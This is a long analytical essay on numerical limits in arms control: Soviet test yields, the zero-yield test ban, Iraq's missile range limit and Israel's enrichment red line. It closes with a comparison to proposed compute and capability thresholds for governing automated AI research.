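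The charge depended on the correction for bias. According to Evernden and Marsh, the US government applied no correction until 1977 and then chose 0.2, although its own specialists had evidence for at least 0.40. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued instead that the Carter administration introduced the correction to avoid confronting Moscow over tests that appeared to be around 300 kilotons.

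Evernden and Marsh checked the correction against Rayleigh waves, a different kind of wave that travels along the Earth's surface and largely avoids the hot rock below. The strength of these waves therefore depends much less on the test site. For 33 Soviet explosions, the uncorrected Nevada formula gave yields three to four times higher than the surface waves did. The two methods agreed if the bias was about 0.35 at the Arctic site and 0.45 at Semipalatinsk. The travel times of P waves also suggested a bias of 0.45 for Semipalatinsk.

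A second argument came from weapon design. Uncorrected yield estimates implied that the Soviet Union carried out no tests between 10 and 14 kilotons in its first three years of underground testing, even though the first stage of a thermonuclear weapon probably yields 10 to 20 kilotons. Correcting for the larger bias made the Soviet pattern look much like the American one. This argument is weaker than the first because it assumes that Soviet designers worked the same way as American ones.

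The seismic evidence did not prove that every Soviet test was below the limit. Even with a bias of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh put the five largest tests at 155 to 195 kilotons, averaging about 175. They suspected that small errors in the formula or unusual rock explained the excess, and saw no technical advantage in testing at 175 kilotons instead of 150. The seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues, whose results the Office of Technology Assessment printed, estimated the six largest tests at Semipalatinsk at 140 to 176 kilotons, averaging 153. They used a smaller bias, 0.35, which would have given higher yields in Evernden and Marsh's formula, so the two groups must have differed on more than the bias.

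Still, the evidence suggests that the Soviet Union observed the limit. Only about 10 of its more than 200 tests since 1974 appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, and the same method gave a similar number for American tests. Lawrence Livermore, a laboratory that designs American nuclear weapons, also concluded that the Soviet Union was observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons. The increase after 1976 may reflect a move of larger tests from the Arctic to Kazakhstan rather than violations. According to later calculations, the largest explosion ever at the main Semipalatinsk testing area was 193 kilotons, in July 1973, before the limit applied.

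### A margin for the tester but not for the observer

Because weapon designers cannot predict a yield exactly, the two governments agreed that one or two slight, accidental breaches a year would not count as violations, although either side could ask for consultations. American officials called this the "whoops" clause. The governments did not agree on a similar margin for errors by the country measuring the test.

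In the 1980s American officials said their yield estimates had a "factor of two" uncertainty, meaning a 95 percent chance that the true yield lay between half and twice the estimate. A Defense Department official told senators in 1987 that a test measured at 150 kilotons might therefore have been as large as 300. The Office of Technology Assessment called this misleading because a 300-kiloton test had less than a 1 in 40 chance of registering as 150 or below. The chance that three such tests would all do so was about 1 in 64,000.

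Those odds hold only for random errors. If analysts overestimate the bias at a site, they underestimate the yield of every test there, and a government that knows this can exploit the error. Analysts can correct it by calibrating the site with explosions of known yield.

Measurement error can also make a compliant country appear to violate the limit. If a country carries out twenty tests at exactly 150 kilotons, any unbiased method will put about half of them above the limit. A method with factor-of-two uncertainty has a 92 percent chance of estimating at least one at 225 kilotons or more. The Office of Technology Assessment compared the limit to a speed limit of 55 miles per hour, which police enforce only when their radar shows a clearly higher speed. Similarly, it thought, an observer should conclude that a violation was likely only if the estimate reached 180 to 190 kilotons.

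The two governments never agreed on such a figure, and the American standard of accuracy changed. In 1974 the United States accepted a factor of two. Once it had an on-site measurement method with a claimed factor of 1.3, it treated that as the requirement.

The dispute also became circular. Under the original protocol, each side would have given the other the yields of two past tests in each distinct geological area, which would have helped to determine the bias in yield estimates. But the exchange depended on ratification, and the US Senate delayed approval partly because those estimates were uncertain. The governments did not exchange the data until June 1988.

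Van der Vink and Paine argue that the technical dispute concealed a political one. President Carter had preferred a complete ban, while the Reagan administration opposed further limits and had little reason to end the argument over verification. This explains why the problem lasted more than a decade when a few calibration tests could have reduced it. Some senators, however, may have sincerely doubted Soviet data that nobody could check.

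### Measuring at the test site

The American on-site method for measuring yield was called CORRTEX. Technicians lowered an electrical cable into a hole drilled beside the one that held the bomb. The shock wave crushed the cable from the bottom up, and instruments on the surface recorded how quickly its working length shortened. Analysts could then calculate the yield from the speed of the shock wave and the properties of the rock.

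In 1988 the two countries tried this at each other's sites in the Joint Verification Experiment. Scientists from both sides measured one explosion in Nevada on 17 August and another at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. The White House said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and unintrusive, and that Moscow should accept its routine use. The Office of Technology Assessment had argued a few months earlier that routine use was unnecessary because distant seismometers could also measure yields to within a factor of 1.3 once a few on-site measurements had calibrated the Soviet site.

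In 1990 the governments combined both approaches in a new protocol to the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty. For any test with a planned yield above 50 kilotons, the other side could measure the shock wave in the ground or use designated seismic stations in the testing country. Above 35 kilotons, it could inspect the site and take rock samples. Because the testing country declared the planned yield, it might have avoided measurement by declaring low yields. The protocol therefore let the other side measure some of the largest tests each year even if few or none exceeded 50 kilotons.

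The Senate approved the treaty unanimously in September 1990, and it entered into force on 11 December. The last Soviet test had taken place on 24 October, so the United States could never use the new measurements on a Soviet test under the treaty.

### From small yields to zero

Negotiations on a complete ban began in Geneva in 1994. The nuclear powers at first wanted the ban to allow very small tests, which they said would help them check that ageing warheads were safe and reliable. By most accounts the United States favoured a ceiling equal to about 2 kg of TNT, Russia wanted about ten tonnes and France a few hundred. For a time the Pentagon pressed for 500 tonnes.

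Each proposed ceiling suited the laboratories of the country that proposed it, and a ceiling high enough to satisfy all of them would have allowed useful weapons experiments. Distant seismometers also could not have reliably distinguished a permitted test of ten tonnes from a forbidden one of twenty. In August 1995 JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded that tests too weak to ignite the fusion gas in a warhead would be of limited value to the United States. By then France and Britain had withdrawn a proposal to allow safety tests, according to UNIDIR's history of the talks, *Unfinished Business*. President Clinton proposed a "zero yield" treaty that month, France also committed itself to zero, and the other nuclear powers later accepted it.

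The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" but does not define an explosion (text reproduced in James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties*, 2026). The 1990 protocol to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty did, as "the release of nuclear energy from an explosive canister". That definition worked for a 150-kiloton limit, but in a complete ban it could have outlawed experiments in which chemical explosives squeeze plutonium and a few atoms split without starting a growing chain reaction. The nuclear powers wanted to continue these experiments and laser fusion research, and a technical definition would have reopened the argument over which experiments to allow. The Clinton administration told the Senate that a definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems.

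Without a treaty definition of a nuclear explosion, the United States relies on a physical criterion. The Congressional Research Service (2024) quotes the State Department's reading that the treaty forbids any test producing "a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction of any kind". In a supercritical reaction, each splitting atom causes more than one other to split on average, so the reaction grows. In a subcritical reaction, it dies out. A subcritical experiment can therefore release some nuclear energy and still count as "zero yield", while a supercritical one may violate the ban with a very small yield. Splitting about a tenth of a milligram of plutonium releases as much energy as 2 kg of TNT.

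The Arms Control Association holds that the negotiating record shows the test ban covers all nuclear explosions. But the Acronym Institute's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997) describes deals among the five main nuclear powers on the treaty's scope. Other countries have to rely on those five to say what they agreed, and critics of the treaty have long suspected that Russia or China understood its scope differently.

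### Disputes near zero

In 2020 the State Department assessed that Russia had carried out experiments with a nuclear yield, but could not confirm any in 2019. It also raised concerns about activity at China's test site. Both countries denied breaking their commitments. The treaty has not entered into force, because the United States, China and several other countries that must ratify it have not done so. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

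On 30 October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would test nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 a senior State Department official, Thomas DiNanno, accused China of carrying out a nuclear explosive test on 22 June 2020 and of using "decoupling" to hide such tests.

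Decoupling means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity, which spreads the pressure over more rock and weakens the tremor. The Office of Technology Assessment thought it feasible for tests below 10 kilotons in salt and below one or two kilotons in other rock. At those sizes, a decoupled test can resemble a small earthquake or a mining blast.

China rejected the accusation. The organisation that runs the treaty's monitoring network said a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart on the day in question. They were far below the level of about 500 tonnes at which the network can reliably detect a nuclear test, and the data alone could not show what had caused them. The United States may have other intelligence, but the public seismic record neither confirms nor disproves the charge.

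In July 2026, China Daily's *Holding the line* (2026) defended China's 30-year moratorium on testing as a sign of restraint. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that American officials were privately discussing their doubts with China. On 30 September, the United States set off chemical explosives underground to improve its detection of low-yield nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reported that the experiment imitated the kind of test China is accused of hiding.

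### Choosing which error to live with

Under a limit of zero, any confirmed nuclear explosion is a violation, so nobody has to estimate its yield or account for the rock beneath it. States also need no margin for tests that register slightly over the limit. This fits the economist Thomas Schelling's argument that simple lines are easier to keep than arbitrary numbers. But a violation near zero may leave no distinguishable signal, whereas tests near 150 kilotons were easy to detect and the dispute was over whether some were moderately too large.

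The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1988 that any complete ban would have a level below which seismologists could not monitor it with confidence. As a gradual alternative, it suggested that the two countries could start with a limit of 10 kilotons, build a monitoring network inside each other's territory, and lower the limit as the network proved reliable. That would have kept the limit close to what inspectors could check, but every step would have required new negotiations over yields and error margins, and small yields are harder to estimate.

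Whether the gap near zero matters depends on what a state could learn from tests too small to detect. Harold Agnew, then director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, wrote in 1977 that tests below 5 or 10 kilotons could do little to improve a country's strategic position. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) concluded that low-yield or hidden tests would not let less experienced states master weapons more advanced than those they could build without testing. The council acknowledged that Russia and China, which the United States now accuses of testing, were better placed to conceal significant tests.

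Visits to test sites could narrow the gap, as they did in 1988, but would have to be more intrusive. Inspectors used CORRTEX in a separate hole to measure a powerful shock wave. To find out whether a tiny chain reaction grew or died out, they would need radiation detectors close to the experiment, where they might also learn something about the weapon's design.

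## Numerical limits used as grounds for force

For years, American officials accused Moscow of testing above 150 kilotons, but responded with protests and demands for better measurement rather than force. In disputes with Iraq and Iran, governments linked numerical limits to military action. The proposed line at fully automated AI research is also meant to be linked to military action.

### Iraq and the 150 km limit

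The UN Security Council's *Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire after the Gulf War. Iraq had to give up all its chemical and biological weapons, but only ballistic missiles with a range above 150 km, along with their major parts and the plants that made them. The resolution did not specify a payload for measuring the range. A later monitoring plan covered any unmanned delivery system that could exceed 150 km "regardless of payload", according to the *Summary of the compendium of Iraq's proscribed weapons programmes* (2006) by UNMOVIC, the UN commission that inspected Iraq from November 2002.

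Because shorter-range missiles remained legal, Iraq kept its missile engineers and factories. Inspectors soon decided that a range limit was not enough to control a missile still in development. The distance of a test flight depends on the fuel load, the payload and when the engine shuts off, and engineers can change all three later. The inspectors added limits that were easier to check. In 1994 they told Iraq to keep the diameter of its missiles below 600 mm, and in 1997 they forbade it to use engines from the SA-2, a Soviet anti-aircraft missile, in surface-to-surface missiles. Iraq never formally accepted these limits, but it produced no missiles that broke them before the inspectors left in December 1998.

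In 2001 Iraq started work on the Al Samoud 2, which was 760 mm wide and used an SA-2 engine. Its diameter and engine broke both of the extra limits, whatever its range. When inspections resumed, Iraq reported that some test flights had exceeded the 150 km range limit. *UN Finds No Long-Range Iraqi Missiles* (Hanely, 2003) puts the number at 13 of 40. The longest flight reached 183 km, 22 percent over the limit, according to Hans Blix, then head of UNMOVIC, in *An Update on Inspection* (2003).

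Iraqi officials replied that the missiles had overshot because they flew without warheads or guidance systems, according to PBS NewsHour's *Iraq Pledges to Destroy Missiles, Inspectors Finalize Report* (2003). They said the finished missile would be heavier and stay within the limit. Aaron Karp, an American missile expert, told Hanely that they had a point. A lighter missile does fly farther, and one without a warhead has little military use. But the monitoring plan limited the range a missile could reach with any payload, so Iraq's argument about the finished version was not a defence under it.

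UNMOVIC put the question to a panel of experts from China, France, Germany, Britain, Ukraine and the United States, who met on 10 and 11 February 2003. A Russian expert could not attend. Using Iraq's own data, the panel concluded unanimously that both versions of the missile could exceed 150 km, and Blix told the Security Council that Iraq could not keep them (Blix (2003), in *Briefing of the Security Council, 14 February 2003*). The panel needed more data from Iraq before it could judge a second missile, the Al Fatah, which had flown 161 km in a test, and that case was still open when the war began. Both missiles had exceeded the limit in tests, but the panel reached a conclusion on only one, so the test distances alone did not decide the matter. UNMOVIC later wrote that expert judgement is necessary when a missile's range is close to the limit.

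On 21 February UNMOVIC told Iraq to start destroying the missiles by 1 March (UNMOVIC, *Twelfth Quarterly Report of the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*, 2003). Iraq called the order unjust but obeyed it. By 17 March inspectors had watched it destroy 72 of the 97 missiles it had declared. The inspectors left Iraq the next day, and the invasion began on 20 March.

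### How much the breach mattered

In mid-February the White House spokesman, Ari Fleischer, called the destruction of these missiles "the next important test" for Iraq, according to Voice of America. Two weeks later, before Iraq had destroyed any, President Bush predicted that Saddam Hussein would give them up and claim to have disarmed. Bush called the rockets "just the tip of the iceberg" (the White House's *President's Remarks 2/27/03*, 2003). When Iraq agreed to the order the next day, Fleischer said it was "not enough" (CBS News' *U.S. Discounts Iraq's Missile Move*). France's foreign minister took the concession as proof that inspections were working.

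The American legal case barely depended on the missile. In its *Letter dated 20 March 2003 from the Permanent Representative* (2003), the US Mission to the United Nations argued that Iraq's "material breaches" of its disarmament obligations had ended the ceasefire and revived the Security Council's 1990 authorisation to use force. The letter mentions neither the Al Samoud 2 nor the 150 km limit. Other governments and some international lawyers replied that only the Council could decide whether a breach was material, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Cites 1991 U.N. Cease-Fire Resolution as the Legal Basis*. Under the American theory, a missile that flew 33 km too far might have justified a war, but nobody had agreed how large a breach had to be or who would judge it.

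Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, asked Tony Blair on 14 March to confirm that Iraq had committed further material breaches. Blair did so the next day. The Iraq Inquiry, which examined Britain's part in the war, found that the precise basis for this decision was not clear.

The war would very probably have gone ahead even if no Al Samoud 2 had exceeded the 150 km limit. The main charge was that Iraq had hidden chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes, and searchers found no stockpiles after the invasion. Inspectors had also found no evidence that Iraq was building a longer-range version of the Al Samoud 2, although they left before they could follow up some leads (UNMOVIC's *The development of Iraq's missile capabilities* (2003)). The 150 km figure worked fairly well as a legal limit. Inspectors identified a breach, experts from governments that disagreed about the war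 confirmed it, and Iraq was correcting it, but this had little effect on the decision to invade.

### Israel's line of 2012

Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, announced a numerical trigger at the UN General Assembly on 27 September 2012. He used a drawing of a bomb to divide Iran's uranium enrichment into three stages, and drew a red line at the end of the second, when Iran would have enough medium-enriched uranium to make one bomb if it enriched the material further. He expected Iran to reach that point by the following spring or summer.

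Netanyahu's argument for this point rested mostly on what Israel could detect and strike. Enrichment plants are large and known to inspectors, whereas Iran could make a detonator in a small workshop that intelligence agencies might never find. The last stage of enrichment could take only weeks, leaving too little time to act.

The speech gave no weight. Officials and analysts put the line at about 240 to 250 kg of uranium hexafluoride gas enriched to nearly 20 percent. That much gas contains about 33 kg of uranium-235, a third more than the IAEA's significant quantity of 25 kg. The extra is needed because some uranium-235 would be left behind in further enrichment.

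The United States did not adopt the line, and President Obama promised only that Iran would not get a nuclear weapon. The political scientist James Lebovic, in Strategic Studies Quarterly (2016), explains the difference partly by military capability. Israel lacked the American air force's refuelling aircraft and heaviest bunker-busting bombs, so it would lose the ability to destroy Iran's programme before the United States did. Israel was also more exposed to an Iranian bomb.

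The IAEA's quarterly reports show what Iran did next. The figures are kilograms of gas enriched to nearly 20 percent.

| Report | Produced in total | Still held as gas |
|---|---|---|
| August 2012 | 189 | 91 |
| November 2012 | 233 | 135 |
| February 2013 | 280 | 167 |
| May 2013 | 324 | 182 |
| August 2013 | 373 | 186 |
| November 2013 | 410 | 196 |

Iran's total production of uranium gas enriched to 20 percent passed 250 kg around the beginning of 2013, but its stock of the gas never did. It turned most of the difference into uranium oxide and used the oxide to make fuel for a research reactor in Tehran. In November 2013 it agreed with six powers to stop enriching to 20 percent, and it then diluted or converted the rest of the gas.

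Some of this looks like deterrence. The stock grew by 44 kg in the first quarter after the August report, but by only 4 kg between May and August 2013, as if Iran were trying to stay below the line. In July 2013, Netanyahu said Iran had not crossed it. However, Iran had already converted about half of its production before the speech, and it needed reactor fuel. The line may have encouraged Iran to convert more, but these figures are not enough to distinguish that effect from Iran's existing plans.

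There is also good evidence of evasion. Converting gas to oxide took it out of the count, but Iran could turn it back into gas, probably within weeks or months. Iran also increased its installed centrifuges from about 11,500 in August 2012 to about 19,000 in November 2013, including some 1,000 of a more powerful type. Once all of them were running, the extra machines would have cut the time for any enrichment job by at least 40 percent, so the same 250 kg of gas would have given Israel less warning in 2013 than in 2012. Lebovic similarly argues that adding centrifuges that produce low-enriched uranium was as dangerous as adding to the 20 percent stock, and could eventually supply a large arsenal.

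The line probably deterred Iran from building up one material for about a year, which gave diplomats some time. But it did not preserve the warning time it was drawn to protect.

Iran eventually crossed Netanyahu's red line. By February 2022 it held about 182 kg of uranium enriched to up to 20 percent, more than the roughly 169 kg of uranium in 250 kg of gas. It also had over 30 kg enriched to up to 60 percent. Netanyahu was out of office at the time. Israel had long used sabotage and assassination against the programme, but it did not openly attack Iran's enrichment plants for another three years.

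### The strikes of June 2025

When Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025, Netanyahu justified the attack by saying that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, had recently taken new steps to turn that material into weapons, and could have a bomb within a year or perhaps a few months. Only the first claim rested on something inspectors had measured. In May the IAEA had reported 408.6 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent. This equals 9.8 significant quantities, so a unit that the agency had adopted for planning inspections had become part of the public case for an attack.

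But Israel had not announced nine bombs' worth as a trigger, and the number does not explain the timing. Netanyahu said he had ordered preparations in November 2024, after Israel killed the leader of Hezbollah, Iran's main ally in Lebanon. Israeli aircraft had also damaged Iran's air defences that October. The IAEA's figure for the 60 percent stock was then 182 kg, about four bombs' worth. The stock more than doubled while Israel was preparing, so its growth may have added urgency, but the weakening of Hezbollah and Iran's air defences probably mattered at least as much.

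The IAEA's findings supported only part of Israel's case. In a separate report that May, the agency found that Iran had used undeclared nuclear material at three sites in a programme that lasted until the early 2000s. It called Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent a serious concern and said it could not confirm that the nuclear programme was entirely peaceful. But it also said it had no credible indications that an undeclared, organised weapons programme was still under way.

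On 12 June, the day before the attack, the agency's board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, that Iran was not complying with its safeguards obligations. The board based this finding on Iran's failure to explain undeclared material and activities. It did not find that Iran had too much enriched uranium, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no maximum. The 2015 nuclear deal did set one, but its remedy for a breach was the return of UN sanctions. Days after the attack, Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's head, said inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon.

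The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June. President Trump said the aim was to destroy Iran's capacity to enrich uranium, and the US government told the Security Council that it had acted in collective self-defence. A few days earlier, the White House had said that Iran could finish a weapon within a couple of weeks if its leader decided to. American officials cited no enrichment level or quantity that Iran had been told would lead to an attack if exceeded. The clearest number was the deadline Trump described after Israel's first strikes, when he wrote that he had given Iran 60 days to make a deal and that it was now day 61.

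### What a number adds to a threat

Netanyahu argued in 2012 that red lines prevent wars because an opponent who knows the limit will stop before reaching it. A numerical limit should make this easier, since both sides can tell when the opponent is getting close. Lebovic sees two dangers in an explicit line. The other side may take it as permission to go right up to the limit, and the government that drew it may feel obliged to fight mainly to protect its reputation. Iran's stock of gas did climb nearly 80 percent of the way to Netanyahu's line.

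A vague line does not avoid these problems. In August 2012 Obama warned Syria against using chemical weapons without saying how much use would matter, what proof he would need or what he would do. A year later a nerve-agent attack near Damascus killed more than 1,400 people, by the American government's count. The breach was clearly not marginal, but Obama asked Congress to approve military action and then accepted a plan for Syria to surrender its declared chemical weapons. Including a quantity in the warning would have made little difference, because the hesitation was about going to war, not whether Syria had crossed the line.

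Lebovic argues that decisions to use force depend mainly on beliefs about what a government wants, and that measurements can distract from them. Japan, for example, keeps more than eight tonnes of separated plutonium at home, over a thousand significant quantities, and nobody threatens to bomb the country. Capability still matters, since Israel would have had little reason to attack an Iran without centrifuges, but a number can trigger an attack only on a state that others already distrust.

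One way to reduce the ambiguity is to choose an event that is hard to mistake. The political scientist Jacques Hymans favours a nuclear test as the point at which a state becomes a nuclear power. A test is a clear signal that foreign observers can usually detect, and using it as the threshold avoids treating countries with large civilian programmes as guilty. Lebovic thinks the best objection is that a state could first hide enough material for several bombs. An attacker that waited for the test would then face more targets, less certainty about where they were, and possibly nuclear retaliation. Netanyahu's line came early enough for Israel to act, but it left more doubt about what Iran intended.

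A threat also needs a promise that compliance will bring safety. Iraq's deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, said his government had agreed to destroy the Al Samoud 2 missiles to "remove any pretext" for war, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Iraqis to destroy missiles today*. Iraq gave up weapons it might have used against the invading army and was invaded anyway. A government that expects an attack whether or not it complies has little reason to respect a limit, however precisely inspectors can measure it.

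## Proposed lines for fully automated AI research

### A fleet of AI researchers

In the best-known proposal for a line at automated AI research, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to deter an "intelligence recursion" by threatening to sabotage it, the same kind of threat Israel made over Iranian enrichment. Hendrycks's example of a fleet of thousands of automated researchers sets the line at an activity. A company could have models capable of this work without crossing the line, as long as it did not run large numbers of them without people. According to MIRI, an appendix to the strategy also lists fully autonomous AI research among its "critical capabilities", next to expert-level virology and highly sophisticated cyberattacks. A company would reach a line set at the capability earlier, because it needs such a model before it can run thousands of copies.

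Hendrycks expects a recursion to take months, long enough for rivals to notice and disrupt it. MIRI objects that the strategy does not define its red line precisely and that the example it gives comes too late. Some researchers think a recursion could happen too fast for anyone to respond. Even if it were slower, MIRI considers the deployment of automated researchers the last moment to react, because the "breakout" from permitted uses, such as automatic programming, to a decisive weapon would be very short. Netanyahu gave a similar reason in 2012 for drawing his line before the final stage of enrichment.

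A second objection is that AI research may not cross the line at any single moment. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare the proposal with nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable. AI research has no equivalent event. If the United States moved towards superintelligence in small steps, China would struggle to say which step crossed the line, a difficulty they call "salami slicing". China might also fail to see the steps if the work took place in hidden or widely scattered data centres.

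MIRI argues that moving the line back to the capability does not solve this. Developers improve their models in broad ways, so a better programmer is probably also a better AI researcher. Developers also cannot reliably predict how good the next model will be, and they can add abilities after the main training is over. A foreign government would have to judge all this through espionage. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, but MIRI calls this circular, because a state needs some way to monitor the line before its threat can work.

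Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years. They accept that a threshold such as "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) would be too vague to deter anyone, but think a less precise line than MIRI wants can work if governments keep talking about what they would not tolerate. They give the example of US generals, who have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on the American power grid with nuclear weapons. The generals have not said how destructive the attack would have to be, and no rival has tested them.

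The example supports only part of the argument. A state would know at once that something had happened if its power grid failed, but it might miss the start of automated research inside a rival's buildings, even if ambiguity about its response may be tolerable in both cases. MIRI would therefore draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which foreign governments can watch more easily.

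### A treaty that would stop earlier

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, 2025) develops this approach into a draft treaty. It proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt AI progress before anyone builds systems that can automate AI research.

The proposed treaty would limit training computation, the number of calculations a developer performs to create a model, as a substitute for limiting what models can do, which nobody can confidently predict before training. It would ban any training run above 10²⁴ operations (a one followed by 24 zeros), and any run above 10²³ that modifies a model from before the treaty. Other runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre, who would first check that the code used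 only techniques on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

Under the counting rule, developers would count either the operations they performed or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever was higher, so they could not lower the total by switching to numbers with fewer bits.

A limit on hardware supports the limits on training. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 together in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. At 8-bit precision and half their peak speed, 16 H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second:

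10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds, or about a week;

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 63 million seconds, or about two years.

Someone with an undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore reach the monitored level quickly, but would need a long time to reach the banned one.

Scher and colleagues describe their numbers as guesses that need more study. The ban would cover training runs smaller than some already completed, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty as a precedent for this, because it made navies scrap capital ships they already had. They also cite the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests, and say that numerical caps prevent disputes over the meaning of qualitative language. That limit is a poor example, because Washington and Moscow argued for more than a decade over whether Soviet tests had exceeded it. But the draft would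 put inspectors inside the data centre, as the 1990 protocol put observers at the test sites, which should avoid much of the trouble with measuring from a distance.

A cap on computation would still weaken with time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. After four years, a developer could match a model that had originally taken 10²⁴ operations with

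10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²² operations,

which 16 H100s could perform in about nine days. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brought about two years' worth at once.

For this reason the treaty would also restrict research. It would cover work that makes general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, helps developers train outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted. A new technical body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which governments monitor, and "prohibited" work, which nobody may fund, teach or publish. This part of the treaty resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention because it has a broad clause with more specific categories beneath it. Scher and colleagues compare it with the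 US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret as soon as anyone produced it.

They think governments could verify the research ban partly because few people have the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands. Inspectors could interview them, and some might report violations. That argument would be much weaker once AIs did the research, because a secret project would then need few human researchers.

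The draft has an unusually fast revision procedure. If delay would create a security risk, the head of the technical body could change the computation thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of restricted research immediately. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the treaty's executive council approved it. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, each with a veto. By comparison, adding the Novichoks to the chemical schedules took about 20 months, though no single state could block that change.

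The computation cap and Hendrycks's red line would apply to different things. A state that set thousands of existing models to work on AI research would cross his line at once but would not reach the cap until it trained a new model. Until then, only the research ban would apply. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that checking what existing models are doing is much harder than checking that nobody is training a new one. In August 2025 they thought this tolerable because existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the field much by themselves. That assumption soon became doubtful. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, said it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that its newest model had crossed the company's threshold for automating AI research.

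### Computation thresholds in law

Existing laws also use training computation, but at higher levels and with milder consequences. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission and assess and reduce the risks, but may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold and update the threshold itself. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) applies above 10²⁶ operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act uses the same computation threshold.

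| Rule | Training computation | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty | Above 10²² | Inspectors must approve and can monitor the run |
| Draft treaty, changes to older models | Above 10²³ | Ban |
| Draft treaty | Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| EU AI Act | Above 10²⁵ | Notification, risk assessment and safety duties |
| California and New York | Above 10²⁶ | Published safety framework and incident reports |

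The draft treaty could therefore ban a run that is a hundred times too small for the American state laws to cover. Exceeding the legal thresholds is lawful but brings duties, as with the declaration thresholds for chemical plants. None of the legal thresholds depends on whether AIs are doing a company's research.

The laws also leave much of the judgement to developers. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the EU and Californian rules expect developers to assess catastrophic risks but mostly do not say how. The EU's code of practice asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. California requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but they set its thresholds themselves. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, companies' voluntary frameworks also provided a foundation for the laws in California,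 New York and the EU.

### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all have thresholds for automated AI research in their safety frameworks, and all three have changed the wording.

| Company | Earlier wording, in summary | Later wording, in summary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2025: automates entry-level AI research; at a second level, dramatically speeds up the scaling of AI | July 2026: can replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles |
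| OpenAI | December 2023: conducts AI research fully autonomously | April 2025: a superhuman research agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024: automates AI research at a fraction of human cost; at a lower level, speeds up progress, for example threefold | September 2025: automates any Google team that improves AI, at similar cost, or AI progress becomes substantially faster than in the past |

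Anthropic's wording has changed the most. In March 2025 it split its threshold into two levels. On 10 February 2026 it judged that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the first, which covered entry-level work, but said the assessment was more subjective than it would have liked. Two weeks later it replaced the whole policy, and the current text no longer includes that level.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, gives two ways to cross the remaining threshold. The first is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that the company observes or expects AI progress at twice the previous rate, with automation plausibly explaining much of the increase. The company measures this doubling against both the rate it would otherwise expect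 and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to research. The February version of the policy instead referred to compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one. Some readers took that to mean doubling researchers' productivity, so Anthropic clarified in April that it meant overall progress in AI capabilities.

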